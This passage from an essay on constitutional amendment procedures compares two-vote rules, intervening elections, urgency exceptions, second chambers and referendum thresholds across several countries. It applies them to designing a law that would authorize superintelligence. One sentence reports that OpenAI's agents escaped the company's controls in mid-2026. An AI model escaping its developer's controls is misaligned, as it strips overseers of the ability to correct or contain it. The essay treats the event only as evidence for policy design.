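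The old text of article 137 required the second reading to take place after the new House had assembled but did not require that House to finish it. A proposal to let courts review statutes against the constitution passed its first reading in 2008, then remained undecided through several elections until the House treated it as lapsed in 2018. By then, the members who could have confirmed it had been elected long after anyone had campaigned on it.

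A recent amendment closed the gap. The House elected after the first-reading law is published must now consider the second reading, and the proposal lapses if the House reaches no decision before its term ends. Supporters can therefore no longer hold an old first vote in reserve until a friendly parliament is elected, which would be a serious risk if a company were prepared to wait ten years for authorization. The Dutch rule also lets the House split a proposal, which Sweden's does not. Splitting is possible even at second reading if two thirds of those voting agree, so members need not reject a good provision to get rid of a bad one.

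In the Netherlands, and in Sweden from 2027, a constitutional amendment needs a bare majority in the first vote and two thirds in the second. The models of waiting give this arrangement little direct support. Messner and Polborn's model favours a larger majority when a failed proposal is voted on again, rather than when a successful one needs confirmation. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, two simple majorities can do better than two supermajorities.

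There is still a practical case for the pattern. A mistaken first vote does no harm, because it has no effect until it is confirmed, so saving the strict test for the vote that brings the measure into force makes sense. The drawback is that opponents with a little over a third of the seats do not need to persuade anyone at the first stage. They can let the measure through, wait for the election and then block it, as the Dutch senators did.

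### Norway, Finland, Iceland and Belgium

Four nearby countries arrange the same elements differently.

| Country | Before the election | After the election | Can the new parliament change the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A member tables the proposal, and parliament publishes it, in the first three years of a four-year term; no vote | Two thirds, with at least two thirds of members present | No; it chooses among the published versions or rejects them |
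| Finland | Majority of votes cast | Two thirds of votes cast | Not materially |
| Iceland | Ordinary majority, followed at once by dissolution | Ordinary majority | No |
| Belgium | Ordinary majorities and the government list the articles open to revision; both chambers then dissolve | Two thirds in each chamber, with at least two thirds of members present | Yes; it writes the text, within the listed articles |

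Norway requires an intervening election but only one vote. Any member can table an amendment before the election, so that stage publicizes a proposal without testing support for it. Members table many proposals shortly before the deadline, often several versions of the same one, and the next parliament chooses among them. This procedure would be a weak filter for authorizing superintelligence, since a single sympathetic member could table a proposal every term so that each new parliament could vote on one.

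Belgium has the opposite weakness. Its outgoing parliament lists the articles that may change but does not have to settle how, so voters elect their representatives without seeing a text. In 2012 the Belgian parliament also bypassed the list. It was allowed to revise the article on the amendment procedure, and it did so by adding a temporary clause that opened many other articles to revision in the same term. Critics objected that this defeated the purpose of the election, but it complied with the wording of the rule. Palau's 1992 exemption worked in much the same way.

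Iceland's procedure has the clearest trigger and the lowest thresholds. Because a successful first vote ends the parliament that cast it, Icelandic legislators have a strong reason to leave amendments until the last days of a term, when an election is due anyway. An automatic election guarantees that voters get a say soon after the first vote, but it may leave little time for debate.

### Skipping the election

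An intervening election can be years away, and a country may need to change its constitution sooner. An urgency exception allows a very large majority to skip the wait. Finland has the clearest example, in section 73 of its constitution.

Ordinarily the Finnish parliament votes to leave a constitutional amendment pending until after the next election. But it can declare the amendment urgent by five sixths of the votes cast and then adopt it immediately by two thirds. If all 200 members vote, urgency takes 167 votes, so 34 members can make the amendment wait for the election. The vote on urgency matters most, since a parliament that reaches five sixths will rarely fall short of two thirds on the amendment itself.

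Finland used this exception in 2018 to give its intelligence services more power. Section 10 of the constitution protected the secrecy of private communications and allowed exceptions mainly for criminal investigations and security checks. The government wanted the services to be able to intercept messages to learn about military activity and other serious threats to national security, even when there was no suspect yet. Its proposal reached parliament in January. In October parliament declared the matter urgent and adopted the amendment, which took effect on the 15th.

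The next election was due in April 2019, six months later. Supporters said the security situation had changed and Finland was behind comparable countries. Finnish constitutional practice allows urgency only where there is a compelling need, and opponents doubted that a six-month wait met that standard. The exception allowed the same parliament to pass the detailed intelligence laws in March 2019, just before its term ended. Without it, voters would have chosen a new parliament while the amendment was still pending. That probably would not have changed the outcome, because support was so broad.

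Finland's constitution also allows limited departures from its provisions by the same procedure. In July 2024 parliament passed a temporary law that let border guards turn away asylum seekers whom a hostile state was using to put pressure on Finland. The vote was 167 to 31. Five sixths of the 198 members voting was 165, so the law passed with two votes to spare. A five-sixths rule therefore seems to be a real constraint, but it did not stop a measure that many legal scholars thought incompatible with Finland's human rights obligations.

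Any such exception is risky because fear produces large majorities. In the imaginary vote, a panicking Riksdag permits superintelligence by 300 to 49 within a week of an intelligence report. Five sixths of 349 members is 291, so the vote would qualify to skip the compulsory delay that was supposed to prevent it. In most emergencies, it is fair to assume that if 300 members out of 349 agree, they probably have a good reason. That assumption is much less convincing when all 300 have relied on one report that none of them had time to check.

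In Sweden, a parliamentary committee can shorten the run-up to the election, but no majority can change a fundamental law without an election. Less protected matters need only a single round of voting. Parliament can change the main provisions of the Riksdag Act, which governs its own procedure, or transfer decision-making powers abroad if three quarters of those voting and more than half of all members agree. From April 2027, both will require three quarters of all members, or 262 votes.

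One of the amendments left pending in 2026 deals with emergencies differently. In a serious peacetime crisis, it would let the Riksdag give the government special powers to issue regulations, but only by a qualified majority, and the Riksdag could withdraw the powers at any time. A drafter would want something close to this for superintelligence, with permission hard to grant and easy to withdraw. The arrangement suits regulations because a government can repeal them, but the power to withdraw permission offers little protection against an act that nobody can reverse.

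A law on superintelligence could still include an urgency exception for new restrictions only. Parliament might need to impose a restriction within days of an accident, and an ordinary majority should be able to do that. A fast route to permission is harder to justify. Its supporters might be right that a rival state is about to succeed, but such claims usually rest on secret evidence and are the easiest way to create a panic. Drafters who want some flexibility could more safely copy Sweden, which allows part of the preparation time to be waived but still requires the election.

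### How fast the normal route can be

The ordinary procedure can be quick. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022. Turkey, whose consent it needed, accused it of tolerating Kurdish militants and demanded tougher laws against terrorism. But Sweden's constitution gave the Riksdag very little room to restrict freedom of association, even for groups that supported terrorism.

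The Riksdag confirmed an amendment to change this on 16 November 2022, 66 days after the election of 11 September, with 278 votes in favour. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2023, less than eight months after the NATO application, and a law against participating in a terrorist organisation followed in June. The amendment passed without a waiver of the election, and its majority was larger than the present two-thirds rule would require.

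Sweden managed this because the government had already introduced the amendment in 2021, for domestic reasons, early enough to meet the nine-month deadline. If ministers had started drafting only when Turkey made its demands, four months before the election, they would have needed 15 of the committee's 17 members to waive the deadline. Without that waiver, they would have had to wait for the election of September 2026.

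The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on when the proposal is introduced. With elections every four years and a nine-month limit, a proposal introduced just in time can win its second vote about eleven months later. One introduced a day too late waits almost five years. If proposals arrived at random, the average would be close to three years. But a developer seeking permission to build superintelligence could plan its application for the last day before the deadline. An authorization rule that relies on an election to provide time for deliberation should also set a minimum number of months between the two votes, long enough for an application timed this way to be examined properly.

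## Making the intervening election count

Even a well-timed application must pass a second vote after a general election. How much protection the election gives depends on what it adds to that vote.

An election campaign may bring the measure to voters' notice. Voters who dislike it can then vote against the members who supported it, and members who expect this may be more careful at the first vote. The election also replaces some members, so a partly different group votes the second time. Waiting for the election also gives experts and opponents time to look for faults in the measure.

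These effects need different conditions. Notice requires the text to be published before anyone votes. For punishment to work, voters must also know where the candidates stand, the candidates must disagree, and the measure must matter more to voters than issues like taxes or hospitals. A change of members can alter the result even if no voter has heard of the measure. Delay doesn't need an election, since a law could require twelve months between the votes.

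### What a second vote adds

Suppose a bad measure passes any single vote with probability 0.2 and a good one with probability 0.8. If the two votes are independent, a bad measure passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a good one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second vote removes four fifths of the false approvals, but it also raises false refusals from 20% to 36% of good measures.

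If the same bloc controls both votes and learns nothing in between, the second vote repeats the first, and the probabilities of passing a bad measure and a good one stay at 0.2 and 0.8. Most legislatures fall between these cases. Let *r* be the probability that the second vote repeats the first, and suppose that otherwise the new legislature judges the measure afresh. A bad measure then passes both votes with probability 0.04 + 0.16*r*, and a good one with probability 0.64 + 0.16*r*.

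| Chance that the second vote repeats the first | Bad measure passes both | Good measure passes both | Good measure's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 |

The last column shows how strongly two approvals suggest that a measure is good. When the second vote is half repetition and half fresh judgment, the ratio is 6 to 1, much closer to the 4 to 1 of a single vote than to the 16 to 1 of two independent votes.

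In this example the second vote lowers the chance of passing by 0.16(1 − *r*) for good and bad measures alike. It is therefore worth having whenever *R*, the ratio of the expected loss from a false approval to that from a false refusal, is above 1. *r* affects only how much the second vote helps.

An election can also bring in a majority that rejects whatever its predecessor passed. If control changes hands one time in three and the new majority always votes no, a bad measure passes both votes with probability 0.13 and a good one with probability 0.53. A good measure is still four times as likely to pass as a bad one, because the second vote stops a third of the measures that passed the first, whether they are good or bad.

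Repeated attempts undo much of the protection. Over four independent two-vote attempts, the probability of at least one false approval rises from 0.04 to 1 − 0.96^4, or 0.15. A good measure would pass with probability 0.98, which is a fair argument for allowing retries when mistakes are reversible. With one attempt per four-year term, four attempts would take about 16 years. Without such a limit, four developers could each get a bill through the first vote before the same election. The outcomes would not be independent, since the same members would judge all four bills, but each bill would give them another chance to make a mistake.

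### Virginia's redistricting amendment

In 2026 a court had to decide what an intervening election is for. Under Virginia's constitution, a majority of all members in each house of the legislature must pass an amendment before "the next general election" of the House of Delegates, the lower house. Both houses must pass it again at the next regular session after that election, and then it goes to a referendum.

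The dispute was about congressional districts. In 2020 Virginians voted to have a bipartisan commission draw them. The commission deadlocked in 2021, so the state's Supreme Court drew the map. Democrats later held six seats under it and Republicans five. When Republican-controlled states began redrawing their own maps in 2025 at President Trump's urging, Virginia's Democrats proposed an amendment that would temporarily let the legislature redraw the districts instead of the commission. The new map would probably have given Democrats ten of the eleven seats.

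| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Early voting for the House of Delegates begins |
| 31 October 2025 | The legislature passes the amendment for the first time, on party lines |
| 4 November 2025 | Election Day |
| January 2026 | The new legislature passes the amendment again, on party lines |
| 27 January 2026 | A trial court voids the legislature's action |
| 13 February 2026 | The state Supreme Court lets the referendum go ahead during the appeal |
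| 21 April 2026 | Voting in the referendum ends, with 1,604,276 yes (51.7%) and 1,499,393 no |
| 8 May 2026 | The state Supreme Court voids the amendment by 4 to 3 |
| 15 May 2026 | The US Supreme Court refuses to suspend that ruling |

By 31 October more than 1.3 million people had voted, about 40% of the eventual total. Levitt (2026) records in *McDougle v. Nardo (also Scott v. McDougle)* that the trial court had several objections to the amendment, including that the first vote on it took place during the election rather than before it. The state Supreme Court decided the case on that point alone.

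In *Scott v. McDougle*, Justice Arthur Kelsey (2026) wrote for the majority that a general election covers the whole period in which voters cast ballots and officials receive them, and that Election Day is only the last day of that period. He relied on dictionaries that define an election as an act of choosing, and on colonial Virginia, where a poll could last for days. He read the constitution's provision that delegates "shall be elected" on a November Tuesday as identifying the moment when someone wins, much as a couple become married at the end of a wedding that lasts for hours.

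His stronger argument was about the purpose of the intervening election, which the state's lawyers conceded is to let voters choose the delegates who will cast the second vote. On their reading, four days, including a weekend, gave voters enough time to learn what the amendment said and where their candidates stood, and one day would also have been enough. People who had already voted in the previous six weeks had no chance to learn either before voting. The state could not name an earlier amendment that the legislature had first passed after voting began.

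Chief Justice Cleo Powell, writing for the three dissenters, answered that an election happens on one day. A state statute defines a general election as one held "on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November", and legislators adopted that wording in 1970, while debating the present constitution. Another statute starts early voting "on the forty-fifth day prior to any election", which makes little sense if early voting is part of the election. Powell also pointed to a clause that protects voters from being compelled to attend court during an election. If each election lasts 45 days, a primary and a general election would hamper the courts for 90 days a year. Kelsey replied that "election" need not mean the same thing in every clause.

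If only the statutes counted, I think Powell had the stronger argument about the words, because the 1970 definition is clear and close in time.

Kelsey's reading fits the purpose of the rule much better. Powell's would keep the change of members and about eleven weeks of delay, but it would let legislators deprive early voters of notice and any chance to respond. Even Kelsey's reading could leave early voters with little notice, because it would apparently have allowed a first vote on 18 September, the day before early voting began.

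The majority held that the referendum did not cure the fault, because its result had no bearing on whether the legislature had followed the procedure. The state, relying on a precedent from 1912, had earlier persuaded the court to wait until after the referendum. If the result had then barred a challenge, the court could never have heard one.

The state then asked the US Supreme Court to suspend the ruling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Denies Stay of Virginia Supreme Court's Redistricting Referendum Decision* (2026) reproduces the state's argument that the Virginia court had misread the federal law fixing a single day for congressional elections, and had taken over a power belonging to the legislature. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order in Pending Case* (2026) denied the request in one sentence, without giving reasons, and AP reported no noted dissent. The order only declined to suspend the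 Virginia judgment, although AP quoted the state's Republican chairman as saying that the justices had confirmed it.

Virginia therefore voted in November 2026 on the old map, and Democrats still gained two seats. Key lawmakers have not ruled out another attempt, according to Political Wire's *Virginia Democrats Won’t Rule Out New Maps* (2026). Farnsworth, in *The Perils of Re-Dedistricting in Virginia*, notes that there is still time before the 2028 congressional elections, but warns that voters may resent a second attempt. If the legislature starts again, it must hold the first vote before early voting opens for the November 2027 House of Delegates election.

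### Whether voters notice

Virginia also offers some evidence on how well an intervening election reflects voters' views of a measure. The court's opinion in the redistricting case cites a count of 63 amendments that the legislature put to voters in the half century after 1971. Voters ratified 54 and rejected nine. All nine had passed two legislative votes with an election between them, so for one amendment in seven, the election didn't stop a measure that voters then rejected. The count leaves out amendments that failed at the second vote, perhaps because of an election, so it can't show how many amendments the intervening elections stopped.

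The redistricting amendment shows how far the two kinds of vote can differ. The November 2025 election enlarged the Democratic majority in the House of Delegates, as a Miami Herald commentary noted. Less than six months later, with turnout only slightly lower, the Democrats' amendment won just 51.7% of the vote. Many people who wanted a Democratic legislature evidently did not want this measure, or at least did not turn out for it.

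Dutch officials have acknowledged that the intervening election does little to involve voters. According to a paper published by the Raad van State, the state's advisory council, the rule's main practical effect is that an amendment needs broad political support over a longer period. The paper still defends the election as a guarantee that could regain its full meaning in some circumstances. Its view of the rule's practical effect is an informed judgment, not a survey finding, but it fits the Dutch habit of holding the intervening election when one was due anyway.

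In *Lage drempels, hoge dijken* (2018), the Dutch state commission on the parliamentary system (Staatscommissie parlementair stelsel), chaired by Johan Remkes, advised keeping both readings and the election between them. According to papers of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, the commission's main concern was that a small minority of senators can block an amendment that the newly elected House has approved by a wide margin.

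The commission therefore recommended that both chambers hold the second reading in a joint session. When the chambers vote separately with all members present, 26 of the 75 senators can block an amendment. In a joint session of 225 members, with two thirds still required, blocking it would take 76 votes. Voters would have more influence over the result, because two thirds of those present would come from the newly elected House. The change was meant to reduce the Senate's power, and senators from the VVD, a centre-right party, objected to it for that reason in the Eerste Kamer's *Voorlopig verslag van de vaste commissie voor Binnenlandse Zaken* (2021).

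Swedish experience is harder to interpret. Ruotsi noted that Sweden had never held a referendum on a constitutional amendment. This probably reflects the main parties' custom of amending the constitution by agreement. It doesn't show that voters are indifferent, because only members of the Riksdag can call a referendum. When the main parties agree on an amendment, an election gives voters little choice about it, however closely they follow the issue.

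The election of September 2026 gave voters a choice on the amendment procedure, since the Sweden Democrats opposed the reform. The party fell from 73 seats to 62, but the result doesn't show whether any voters left because of its position on voting thresholds. Seven amendments were pending at once, and a voter who liked four of them and disliked three couldn't express that with one ballot. Norwegian voters often face even more pending amendments.

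Voters might pay more attention to superintelligence than to the rules for appointing mayors. People who expect to lose their jobs, or fear for their lives, have a reason to ask candidates about it. The Dutch guarantee could regain its meaning in this case, but a drafter shouldn't depend on that, because a recession or a war could easily dominate the campaign.

### Protection without attentive voters

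The best defence of the rule holds even if voters never think about the measure. When the Dutch government followed the commission's advice, it said that the intervening election prevents drastic changes based on a single election result. A party that wins unusually well because of a scandal or an economic crisis has to win again before it can change the constitution.

Uncertainty about the next election also affects the first vote. Suppose a coalition with 176 of the Riksdag's 349 seats wants to permit a training run. If it loses two seats in the election, it will no longer have a majority of all members at the second vote, so it has a reason to seek opposition support from the start. The opposition can ask for better safety tests in return. A rule requiring two simple majorities can thus produce some of the cross-party agreement that a supermajority rule would require, without giving any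 fixed minority a veto.

The effect is weak when a party is confident of winning. It also depends on seats changing hands between parties, rather than on new members. If 100 members retire and their successors follow the same party leaders, *r* stays close to 1. In Virginia, only the House of Delegates faced election in 2025, so the same state senators could vote both times, except where a seat had become vacant.

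Delay helps if something relevant comes to light before the second vote. If a legislature had voted in June 2026 to permit a dangerous training run, its members would have learned a month later that OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's controls. A second vote that autumn would have let them act on the news. A fixed interval without an election would have given them the same opportunity, so the reason to add an election is that it may produce a different majority and, less reliably, draw voters' attention to the decision.

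### Drafting choices

The deadline for the first vote should be counted back from the day the first ballots become available, including postal ballots and ballots for voters abroad. A deadline six months before that day would leave time for a campaign. Sweden's new limit, four months before the election, is also workable, because early voting there starts only 18 days before election day.

Any other period that ends with a vote needs the same care. Virginia's constitution requires a 90-day delay between the second legislative vote and submission to the voters. Voting in the 2026 referendum began on 6 March, about seven weeks after the January legislative vote, and ended more than 90 days after it. The court had already voided the amendment, so it did not need to decide whether seven weeks was long enough.

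The two-vote rule should also itself set the deadline and the consequence of missing it. Boston 25 News' *Maryland’s top court allows Democratic-backed congressional redistricting measure on November ballot* reports that legislators passed a redistricting amendment on 4 August 2026, after the deadlines in an ordinary statute for certifying ballot questions and taking public comment. Maryland's Supreme Court still sent the amendment to the voters.

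The next requirement is to publish the text, and Virginia's history shows how this can fail. From 1870 its constitution required publication for three months before the election. Legislators dropped this rule from the 1971 constitution, partly because they were unsure what counted as publication. A statute still required court clerks to post each proposed amendment at the courthouse door three months before the election, which was impossible for an amendment passed only four days before. The legislature later repealed the statute. The majority did not decide whether the failure to post mattered, but Powell thought clerks' omissions could not invalidate an amendment.

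Powell had a point, since one careless or hostile clerk could defeat a measure if its validity depended on every clerk. A drafter can avoid this by having one official publish the text in one place and starting the waiting period on the day of publication. If the official is late, the measure is delayed but does not fail. An independent body should write the accompanying summary. Virginia's legislators put a question on the ballot asking voters whether to "restore fairness", which few people would oppose in principle.

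Voters also need to know where candidates stand. A recorded first vote shows this for sitting members but not for their challengers. By law, election officials could ask every party and independent candidate to declare for or against the pending permission, or to promise a free vote, and could publish the answers with the official list of candidates. Compelling an answer might violate free speech protections in some countries, and evasive candidates could still give useless answers. Printing "no position given" beside the name of anyone who declines would avoid compulsion and still give voters some information. These declarations should not bind members at the second vote, because new evidence may give them good reason to change their minds.

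Courts need time to settle procedural challenges before a permission takes effect. In Virginia the ruling came 17 days after the referendum and before any election under the new map, so the state could return to the old one. A ruling 17 days into the training of a superintelligence might also come in time, but a ruling after a developer had released the weights would come too late. Such disputes are likely to recur. *Virginia abortion amendment faces legal challenge, even if voters approve it* (DeLaura, 2026) reported another claim that legislators had failed to follow the proper procedure. Less than two weeks later, Henrico Citizen's *Virginians protect gay marriage, voting rights and reproductive rights in state Constitution* reported that amendment's approval. An authorization law could set a short deadline for challenges and suspend the permission until the courts have decided them.

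The drafter also has to decide whether a snap election counts. In Britain, polling day falls 25 working days after the dissolution of parliament. If any general election were enough, a prime minister with a large lead in the polls could win the first vote, have parliament dissolved the same week and hold the second vote within two months. But excluding all early elections would be too strict, because a snap election fought over the permission might give voters more notice than an ordinary one.

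A better test is how long the text has been public. An early election should count only if the official published the text at least six months before the first ballot became available. If the election comes sooner, the pending permission should lapse, and the new legislature can start again with its own first vote. A government could call an early election to end a pending permission it disliked, but that would only leave the ban in place.

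## Adding a second chamber or a referendum

Under a two-vote rule, two sets of legislators must approve a measure, one after the other. Bicameral concurrence requires approval from two sets who sit at the same time, and a referendum puts the measure to the voters. How much harder a second chamber makes it to pass a measure depends on who sits in that chamber, while the effect of a referendum depends on how its rules treat people who don't vote.

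### How two chambers can amount to a supermajority

In a hypothetical country with five regions, two large regions have 35% of the voters each and three small ones have 10% each. A bill to authorize superintelligence has the support of 61% of voters in the large regions and 41% in the small ones, or 55% overall. Legislators vote as the people they represent would.

The lower chamber has 200 seats and mirrors the national vote, so it passes the bill by 110 to 90. The upper chamber has 100 seats, 20 for each region regardless of population. Each large region sends 12 supporters and each small one sends 8, so the bill fails there by 48 to 52.

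If both chambers mirror the national vote, the bill wins 110 of 200 seats in one and 55 of 100 in the other, so the second vote only repeats the first. The regional chamber would also add nothing if one disciplined party controlled both chambers, because its senators would follow their leaders whatever their regions thought.

In the first case the country has a supermajority rule that nobody wrote down. Let *s* be the small regions' share of voters, *S* their share of upper-chamber seats, and *g* the gap in support between large and small regions. If support in the large regions is *x*, it is *x* − *sg* nationally and *x* − *Sg* in the upper chamber. For the upper chamber to pass the bill, national support must therefore exceed:

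1/2 + (*S* − *s*)*g*

In the example, *S* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.3. A gap of 20 points puts the hidden threshold at 56%, just above the bill's 55%, and a gap of 40 points puts it at 62%. If there is no gap, or if the small regions are more supportive than the large ones, 50% is enough.

Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, reaches a similar result by imagining one large assembly divided into two chambers. If the division is unrelated to members' views, a bare majority of the whole assembly is enough to win in both. Otherwise the share of all members that a bill needs rises quickly. For example, the US House of Representatives has 81% of the seats in Congress. If 86% of a bill's supporters sit there, then by Przeworski's formula the bill needs about two thirds of all members of Congress to pass the Senate as well.

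Przeworski credits the point to the law professor Saul Levmore, who compared two chambers with a single chamber under a higher threshold. In *Bicameralism*, Levmore (1992) expected a second chamber to make legislation less hasty and preserve the status quo more often. He preferred it to an open supermajority rule partly because it is "more subtle", while the open rule looks undemocratic. Przeworski agrees about the effect but prefers explicit rules about which issues need which majority.

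For authorizing superintelligence, Przeworski's argument is stronger. A stated threshold of 60% is the same for every bill, but a hidden one depends on where the opponents live, which drafters can't know years ahead. American opponents of superintelligence might be strongest in small states, which the Senate favours, or those states might welcome data centres and the jobs they bring.

### Buying a majority

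*The Bicameral Legislature*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), examines how a second chamber affects vote-trading, in which legislators support each other's bills. In a single chamber elected by districts, a bill needs the votes of only a bare majority of members, and each of them needs to please only a bare majority of the voters at home. Just over a quarter of the voters can therefore get what they want if they care enough to trade for it.

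Suppose a second chamber has districts that cut across the first. The organisers then need a quarter of the voters for each chamber. Voters who count towards both majorities can demand twice as much as the others, because replacing one of them takes two people. The organisers therefore have no reason to prefer them, and the two groups overlap only by chance. *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012) gives the total as 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16, or 7/16 of the voters. A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority rule to make the organisers recruit as many.

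If the two chambers have identical districts, the figure stays at a quarter. A second chamber also makes little difference when people on both sides care equally, because a measure then needs about half the voters either way. Two well-designed chambers therefore obstruct a small group that wants something badly but barely hinder ordinary majorities, whereas a plain supermajority obstructs both.

An AI developer, together with its investors and suppliers, could be a small group of this kind. Buchanan and Tullock listed promoting scientific discovery among the subjects on which both sides are likely to feel equally strongly, but they were not considering a product sold by a few very rich sellers.

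Przeworski finds the argument peculiar and doubts that it was made sincerely. He replies that the simplest remedy for an electoral system that lets a quarter of the voters win is proportional representation. He is right about countries that can change their electoral system, but someone drafting a law on AI usually has to work with the existing legislature.

### What makes a second chamber different

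Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason for a second chamber unless it represents people on a significantly different basis. Jeremy Bentham, according to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?*, thought a second chamber representing the same people was useless at best. But James Wilson, a framer of the American constitution, argued that two bodies can pool information better than one even if they have the same voters. *Blind Tradition?* adds that each chamber may instead leave the hard work to the other.

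American state legislatures offer a test of what a second chamber adds, because their two chambers represent much the same people. *The Senate*, a law review article, recounts that courts have repeatedly told states since the 1960s that they may not copy the federal Senate, because every citizen's vote must have equal weight in both chambers. Brown and Garlick (2023) used more than 180,000 bills from 44 states to study how far one chamber affects what the other passes. They argue that legislators without enough time and staff trust the first chamber to have vetted its own bills. A second chamber judging a superintelligence bill would need its own technical advisers, or it may approve the bill without checking it independently.

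Three well-known upper chambers differ from their lower chambers in different ways.

| | Dutch Senate | US Senate | UK House of Lords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most members | Provincial councillors | The voters of each state, two senators per state | Prime ministers |
| Term | Four years, on a different timetable from the lower house | Six years, with a third of the seats elected every two years | Usually life |
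| Power over an ordinary bill | Can reject it but not amend it | Can reject or amend it | Can amend it, or delay it by about a year |

In the Netherlands, the timing of elections can give the two chambers very different majorities. In 2023 the four governing parties had a majority in the House of Representatives but won only 24 of the 75 Senate seats, so they needed opposition senators' votes to pass any bill. A farmers' party with one member in the House became the largest party in the Senate, with 16 seats. Dutch senators can't amend bills, so to get a safety test added to a bill authorizing superintelligence, they would have to threaten to reject the bill until the government agreed to change it.

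The US Senate has a different electorate from the House and longer terms. The 26 least populous states have less than a fifth of the population but elect a majority of senators. Only a third of senators face the voters at each election, so voters can't replace the whole Senate in a single wave of fear or enthusiasm. Grofman and colleagues note that the *Federalist Papers*, essays written in 1787 and 1788 to defend the new constitution, relied on both the longer terms and the different electorate in their argument.

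The Senate is a substantial obstacle in practice. Przeworski cites a study by Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh that found that 45% of the bills the House passes never come up for a vote in the Senate. In their model, senators treat the size of the House majority as evidence of a bill's quality, and pass a House bill only if about four fifths of the House supported it.

The House of Lords is unelected, and no party has a majority there, but the House of Commons can override it. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, most bills become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes them in two successive sessions, with at least a year between the main debate in the first and the final vote in the second. If the Lords object to such a bill, the Commons must therefore pass it twice, with no election required between the votes. The delay would be useful against panic, but a government with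 a secure majority could wait. A bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years is already an exception and needs the Lords' consent. If Sobel's ban became law, Parliament could also require the Lords' consent to repeal it.

Upper chambers that can only delay are a minority. Przeworski counted 6,019 yearly observations of two-chamber legislatures since 1788. In 77% of them, both chambers had to agree to a bill, and in 21%, one chamber could only delay it or ask for reconsideration.

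Governments have a motive to get rid of a second chamber that is good at obstructing them. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish a strong upper house if its party make-up did not consistently match the lower house's. Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished theirs, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. Many of the chambers most likely to survive may therefore add little as a check. A rule that involves the second chamber only in rare and grave decisions would annoy governments less often than a general veto, and so might last longer.

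### How referendums count votes

The simplest referendum rule requires more yes votes than no votes. A country can make it stricter by requiring a larger share of the votes, a minimum turnout, yes votes from a minimum share of the whole electorate, or a majority in enough regions as well as nationally. Palau required 75% of the votes. Other countries have had close results under the other three rules.

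| Referendum | Rule | Yes share of valid votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1939 | 45% of the electorate must vote yes | 91.9% | Failed, with 44.5% of the electorate |
| Denmark, 1953 | 45% of the electorate must vote yes | 78.8% | Passed, with 45.8% of the electorate |
| Australia, 1977, on holding elections for both chambers together | Majority nationally and in four of six states | 62.2% | Failed, with three states |
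| Montenegro, 2006 | 55% of valid votes and 50% turnout | 55.5% | Passed |
| Switzerland, 2020, on companies' conduct abroad | Majority nationally and in at least 12 of 23 cantonal votes | 50.7% | Failed, with 8.5 cantonal votes |

In May 1939, Danes voted on a new constitution that would have reformed the upper chamber. The vote was 966,277 to 85,717 in favor, but fewer than half the electorate took part, and the yes side fell about 12,000 votes short of the requirement. In 1953 a much smaller share of voters supported another new constitution, which abolished the upper chamber, but it passed because turnout was ten points higher. Section 88 of that constitution, which is still in force, lowered the requirement for later amendments to 40% of the electorate.

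In the 1939 result, staying away counted as a no, as it does when a legislature requires a majority of all its members. This looks more reasonable for a permanent act, because indifference is not consent, though it looks absurd to anyone who thinks that only people who vote should count.

A minimum turnout works much worse than an electorate-share rule, though the two seem to serve the same purpose. Suppose 48% of the electorate would vote yes, 10% would vote no, and the rule requires half the electorate to take part. The opponents lose if they vote, because turnout is 58%, but win if they stay at home, because turnout falls to 48%. Under an electorate-share rule they gain nothing by staying at home, since the share of the electorate voting yes stays the same. Italy's referendums to repeal laws have a minimum turnout rule. In June 2025 politicians in the governing parties encouraged abstention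 from five votes on labour law and citizenship, and turnout of about 30% made all five invalid.

Montenegro's referendum was on leaving its union with Serbia, and the European Union had insisted on the 55% threshold. The yes side won by 230,661 votes to 185,002, about 2,000 more than it needed. If it had received 54%, most voters would have chosen independence without getting it, and both sides would have claimed victory. Moldovanu and Rosar contrast this rule with the simple majority used in Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, where the no side won with 50.6%. By their model's standard, 55% is still low for an irreversible step.

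Double majorities work much like a regional second chamber. Australians have approved only eight of the 45 constitutional amendments put to them, and five of the failures had a national majority but too few states. Western Australia, South Australia and Tasmania have about a fifth of the population, so narrow majorities in those states, about a tenth of the country's voters, can block an amendment. This is sensible if the danger is that large regions will exploit small ones. But a superintelligence that escaped control would harm every region, so a regional majority has little to do with the mistake an authorization rule has to prevent, and requiring a minimum share of the electorate is the better choice.

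### Whether harder rules reduce change

All these devices are based on the assumption that a harder procedure leads to fewer changes. Political scientists have tested this on constitutional amendments, with conflicting results. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake and colleagues, 2023) lists six studies that suggest rigid rules reduce amendments and four that found no effect.

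One of the six is by Donald Lutz, who in 1994 built an index of how hard constitutions are to amend. Across the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries, he found that harder procedures and shorter texts each went with fewer amendments. Astrid Lorenz later had trouble applying his index to countries he had not covered.

Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, used a much larger collection of up to 790 past and present constitutions. They tested whether the voting threshold, the number of bodies that must approve, a requirement for votes in several sessions, and other features predicted how often a constitution was amended. They also included "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Amendment culture predicted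 how often constitutions were amended, but the rules did not, and higher thresholds were even associated with slightly more amendments.

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, studied 94 democracies and reached the opposite conclusion. He adds up the share of votes needed at each stage. A simple majority counts 0.5, and a referendum or a second vote after an election adds another 0.5. Two chambers count as one if their party make-up is identical, and the score rises the more they differ. Germany, which requires two thirds in both chambers, scores 0.86. Sweden's two simple majorities come to about 1.0, and its new rule will raise that to about 1.17.

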